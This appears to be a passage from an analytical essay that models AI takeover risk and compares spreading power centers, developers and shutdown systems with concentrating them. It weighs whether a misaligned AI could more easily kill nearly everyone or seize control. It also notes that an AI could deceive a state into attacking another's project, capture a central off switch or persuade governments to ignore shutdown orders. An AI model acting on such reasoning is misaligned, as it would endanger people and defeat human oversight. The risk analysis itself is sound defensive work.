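| AI systems still need human workers | Killing nearly everyone | They would lose the people who keep them running |
| Each remote group takes a separate effort to reach | Killing nearly everyone | They could miss only one person in 1.6 million |
| AI systems can run without people, and one cause of death reaches everyone | Possibly taking control | Each government might still take a separate effort |
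| People keep some chance of regaining power for centuries | Possibly keeping control | Control needs constant upkeep, while extinction is permanent |
| AI systems already have secure control and fast-growing industry | Neither, by much | People could die as a side effect unless the AI systems chose to spare them |

The first assumption holds in 2026, so an AI system that killed nearly everyone would soon stop working. That would not deter a system that did not care about its own survival, but such a system would probably stop working before it reached the most isolated people. For now, taking control while leaving most people alive is likely to be easier, so the difficulty of killing everyone is not evidence that humanity would keep its power.

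The second assumption could remain true after the first has failed. An AI that no longer needed workers might still need a lot of resources to search every island and forest, and might see little reason to try. The people living there would survive the takeover, but they could die decades later if the AI's industry reached them.

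## When more centers help and when they add risk

Governments and companies have to decide whether to spread chips, defenses and AI development across more places or keep them in a few. Adding a center of power helps most when few others exist and it shares little with them. But a center that builds powerful AI is also another place where a takeover could start.

### What one more center is worth

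An added center changes the outcome only if every other center fails and it survives. In the formula for shared failures, c is the chance of a common cause that disables every center, and q is each center's chance of failing without one. Going from n centers to n + 1 therefore reduces the chance of losing them all by:

(1 − c) × qⁿ × (1 − q)

The table gives this reduction in percentage points, with c at 5 percent.

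| Change | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding a second center | 23.8 | 8.6 |
| Adding a fifth center | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Adding a tenth center | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| Halving the common cause, with nine centers | 2.5 | 1.5 |

When each center has an even chance of failing, halving the chance of a common-cause failure reduces the risk about 27 times as much as adding a tenth center. Even cutting that chance from 5 to 4.9 percent would help slightly more than the tenth center. Against an adversary that defeats each center nine times out of ten, adding the tenth center reduces the risk more than twice as much as halving the chance of a common-cause failure. The two options are equal when each center has about a 78 percent chance of failing, so the better choice depends on how strong an adversary the analyst expects. It also depends on how long each option takes and what risks it brings. Governments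 could change cloud contracts and test their backups within a few years, whereas a tenth nuclear state would take longer to arm and would bring its own risk of war.

These figures hold only if the new center is as separate as the old ones. Suppose nine governments rent computing power from three companies, and each company has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all nine governments lose their systems is 0.1 percent. Adding a tenth government that rents from one of the same companies doesn't change that. If the tenth runs its own equally reliable systems, the chance that all ten lose their systems falls to 0.01 percent. Moving one of the original nine to its own systems would reduce the risk by the same amount, as long as the other eight still used all three companies.

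Extra centers can also weaken the existing ones. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can make nuclear facilities less secure. Guards may try less hard if they expect their colleagues to act, and any new guard might be working for the attackers. Governments could likewise each wait for another to shut down a dangerous AI system.

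Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six achieves nothing. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 percent less effective than they were, the force's overall effectiveness soon approaches 100 percent. Bunn recommended realistic exercises to find out which assumption is closer to reality. Governments could likewise practice a joint shutdown to see whether more participants speed it up or delay it.

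Bunn also pointed out that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 would make little difference. This is a good argument for having many centers if they are similarly strong. It is weaker for AI computing power, because an AI that captured the United States would gain most of the world's supply.

### When the new center builds frontier AI

An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying when another fails, but it is also one more engine that could explode. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* recounts this example from Sagan. The example also applies to AI developers, because any one of their systems could attempt a takeover.

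If each of m developers has an independent chance p of building an AI that attempts a takeover, the chance that at least one does is:

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is, for illustration, 5 percent, the chance is about 14 percent for three developers, 37 percent for the nine now at or near the frontier, and 40 percent for ten.

A takeover attempt still has to succeed. Suppose three developers each have a 5 percent chance of starting a takeover, and nine other centers oppose it, with q at 50 percent and c at 5 percent. In the table, several attempts count as one.

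| Change | Chance a takeover starts | Chance it defeats every center | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.3% | 5.2% | 0.74% |
| Add seven centers that only defend | 14.3% | 5.0% | 0.71% |
| Add seven developers that also defend | 40.1% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Halve the common cause | 14.3% | 2.7% | 0.38% |

Adding seven developers nearly triples the risk, even though each one also counts as a defender. More developers would help only if there were very few other defenders. If developers were the only centers of power, and could oppose their own AI systems as well as one another's, the risk would fall from 2.6 percent with one developer to 1.7 percent with six, then rise to 2.0 percent with ten.

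An analyst should therefore separate the centers that only help with defense from those that also build frontier AI. An army, an electricity company or a government running older, well-tested models can help resist a takeover without training new ones. A government that lets a frontier model run its networks is harder to classify, because it doesn't add a developer but does give an existing developer's AI another place to act.

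Developers are unlikely to be independent of one another. If they all train their systems in the same way, and the only danger is a 5 percent chance that this method produces AI that attempts a takeover, the chance of an attempt is 5 percent whether there is one developer or ten. Competition could raise the risk. If having ten rivals led each to cut corners, and each developer's independent chance of producing such an AI rose to 8 percent, the chance of at least one attempt would be 57 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that racing encourages secrecy.

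*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it "global Russian roulette" when several powers each accept a double-digit risk of losing control for fear of falling behind. If five powers each accepted a 10 percent risk, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would lose control. The paper contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If ten AI developers each met that standard, their combined risk would be only 0.003 percent, so the number of developers would hardly matter.

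### Whether one developer would be safer

One argument for having a single AI developer is that ten developers would each have to be about ten times as safe to pose the same total risk. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, examines this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can. Forethought expects that merging Western projects would reduce racing among them. But China might respond by speeding up, and the merged project might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect but would be a more attractive target for thieves.

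Several projects can also make one another safer by examining rivals' systems and competing for customers who want reliable AI. If one of them found a dependable way to control its systems, the others could adopt it. The calculation with a fixed p leaves out these benefits and the harm from racing.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a few people too much power. Government rules could limit what the project did, but its leaders might ignore those rules once they were powerful enough. This is a serious objection, but an analyst should estimate the risk of human dictatorship separately from the risk of AI takeover, since a plan that reduces the chance of a takeover could still make a dictatorship more likely.

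### Resilience, a halt or deterrence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few holders creates single points of failure. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The restrictions could also be undone if the model's weights leaked. Some safety research requires access that only the holders' own researchers would have.

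They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. Their recommendations include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for people who defend software. They also favor competition, open models and having several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that these last three policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

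Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the 5 percent figure, because they think estimates of such risks have no sound basis and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. Without that figure, the calculation would show how the danger grows with the number of developers, but not how large it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that made nuclear weapons easier to restrict. Because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, restrictions might give defenders a little time, but a cheaper way to train models could make those restrictions ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They concede that this requires many agencies to work together, which the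 US government does badly.

Most of these measures strengthen defenders without adding a developer, so people who favor restrictions could support them too. The conflict is over open models and competition, which give more people and organizations access to powerful AI.

Advocates of an international halt want nobody to build the next generation of AI until researchers know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computer operations and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing models. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

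The proposal also restricts some AI research, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what would take about 3,900 today. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. They think society cannot rely on resilience alone, because some attacks may take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against.

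Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary halt, since armies want many of the capabilities it would forbid. They also reject a race by one country to monopolize superintelligence, because its rivals would not wait to see whether it succeeded. They propose deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. States would deter one another from reckless projects by threatening to sabotage them, and would cooperate to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Each would also strengthen its own economy and armed forces, partly by making chips at home.

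Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, is a deterrence plan in which several states keep advanced AI but each can stop the others from rushing to build superintelligence. That gives humanity more than one center able to act against a dangerous project. The plan works only if states can see what their rivals are building. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states probably can while frontier training takes thousands of chips, but that this could change. A misaligned AI might also deceive one state into attacking another's safe project, which would deprive people of computing power they needed for their own defense.

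### How concentration helps both inspectors and attackers

Inspectors can monitor AI partly because it still depends on a few suppliers. Barnett and Scher explain that advanced training needs many chips, that large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and that few companies can make them. TSMC and ASML each dominate a necessary step in production, so a small group of governments could track nearly every new AI chip.

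If governments moved chips from hundreds of sites into a few dozen monitored ones, inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but a misaligned AI would also have fewer places to capture. To lower the total risk, a monitoring plan therefore has to cut the chance of a takeover attempt by a larger factor than it raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose ten developers together pose a 40 percent chance of an attempt, and an attempt has a 5.2 percent chance of success, for a total risk of 2.1 percent. If a halt cuts the chance of an attempt to 5 percent but concentration raises the chance of success to 20 percent, the total falls to 1 percent. If concentration raises the chance of success to 50 percent, the total rises to 2.5 percent.

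Building chip factories in more countries raises a similar problem. A country with its own supply chain is better protected if Taiwan's factories close, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want more production in the United States. But Barnett and Scher warn that if countries can make their own AI chips, inspectors lose the advantage of a concentrated supply chain. Governments could build the factories and still require them to report every AI chip they make, though each country would then have to trust or check the others' reports.

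Shutdown systems may be the most dangerous thing to concentrate. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch," the laws, institutions and equipment needed to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They recognize that a misaligned AI might use it to shut off other AI systems, including those that people rely on. If one switch could stop every AI system, its failure or misuse could disable all the defenders that needed AI at once.

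Countries could also build advanced AI together. A joint project could slow down for safety without fear of being overtaken, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that it might become more powerful than any single member country. The project would leave only one possible source of a takeover, but it would also put much of the world's AI capacity in one place.

### Shared monitoring and separate means of resistance

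Governments can monitor AI without concentrating everything. They could agree on common rules for large training runs while keeping their own armies, power grids, emergency plans and tested AI models. Several proposals would do part of this.

Scher and colleagues come closest. Their agreement has common rules, but the United States and China would each verify compliance independently. If each country's inspectors had a 20 percent chance of missing a secret project, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 4 percent of the time. That benefit would shrink if both used the same AI model to analyze satellite images or chip records. The agreement also lets people keep existing chips and models, so a country could still use AI to defend itself. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government that broke the agreement could restart large training runs quickly. Dismantling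 the chips and their supply chain might delay a restart by a decade or more, but it would also take chips away from defenders.

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to spread out AI development as well as defense. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* calls for nonprofit laboratories in several countries to work together on defending against rogue AI, under international, democratic oversight. He wants to avoid both a single point of failure and too much concentration of power. Such a network could survive the loss of one laboratory. But if its members trained frontier models, a takeover could start at any of them, so they would need common safety rules and a way to stop one another's experiments.

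Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors a coalition of democratic countries for the first project to develop AGI, with fixed voting shares under a temporary arrangement. This would divide control of the project among governments but would not by itself divide the project's computers. If the project's AI escaped control, the governments' votes would matter less than each government's ability to act without the project's help.

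The authority to shut systems down is the hardest to divide. If a dangerous AI is running in only one country, that country should be able to stop it without waiting for an international vote. But if it has copies in 30 countries, and each government has an independent 95 percent chance of shutting down the copies on its territory, the chance that all 30 succeed is only 21 percent.

A central switch would avoid this problem but would be a tempting target. Governments could instead let a shared body issue the order but keep control of the means of carrying it out. Each government should also have more than one way to stop the data centers on its territory, a kind of redundancy that Barnett and Scher recommend studying. If every country had a second method that was equally reliable and fully independent, the chance that all 30 countries succeeded would rise from 21 to 93 percent. A second method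 would help if equipment failed, but not if the AI had persuaded a government to ignore the order.
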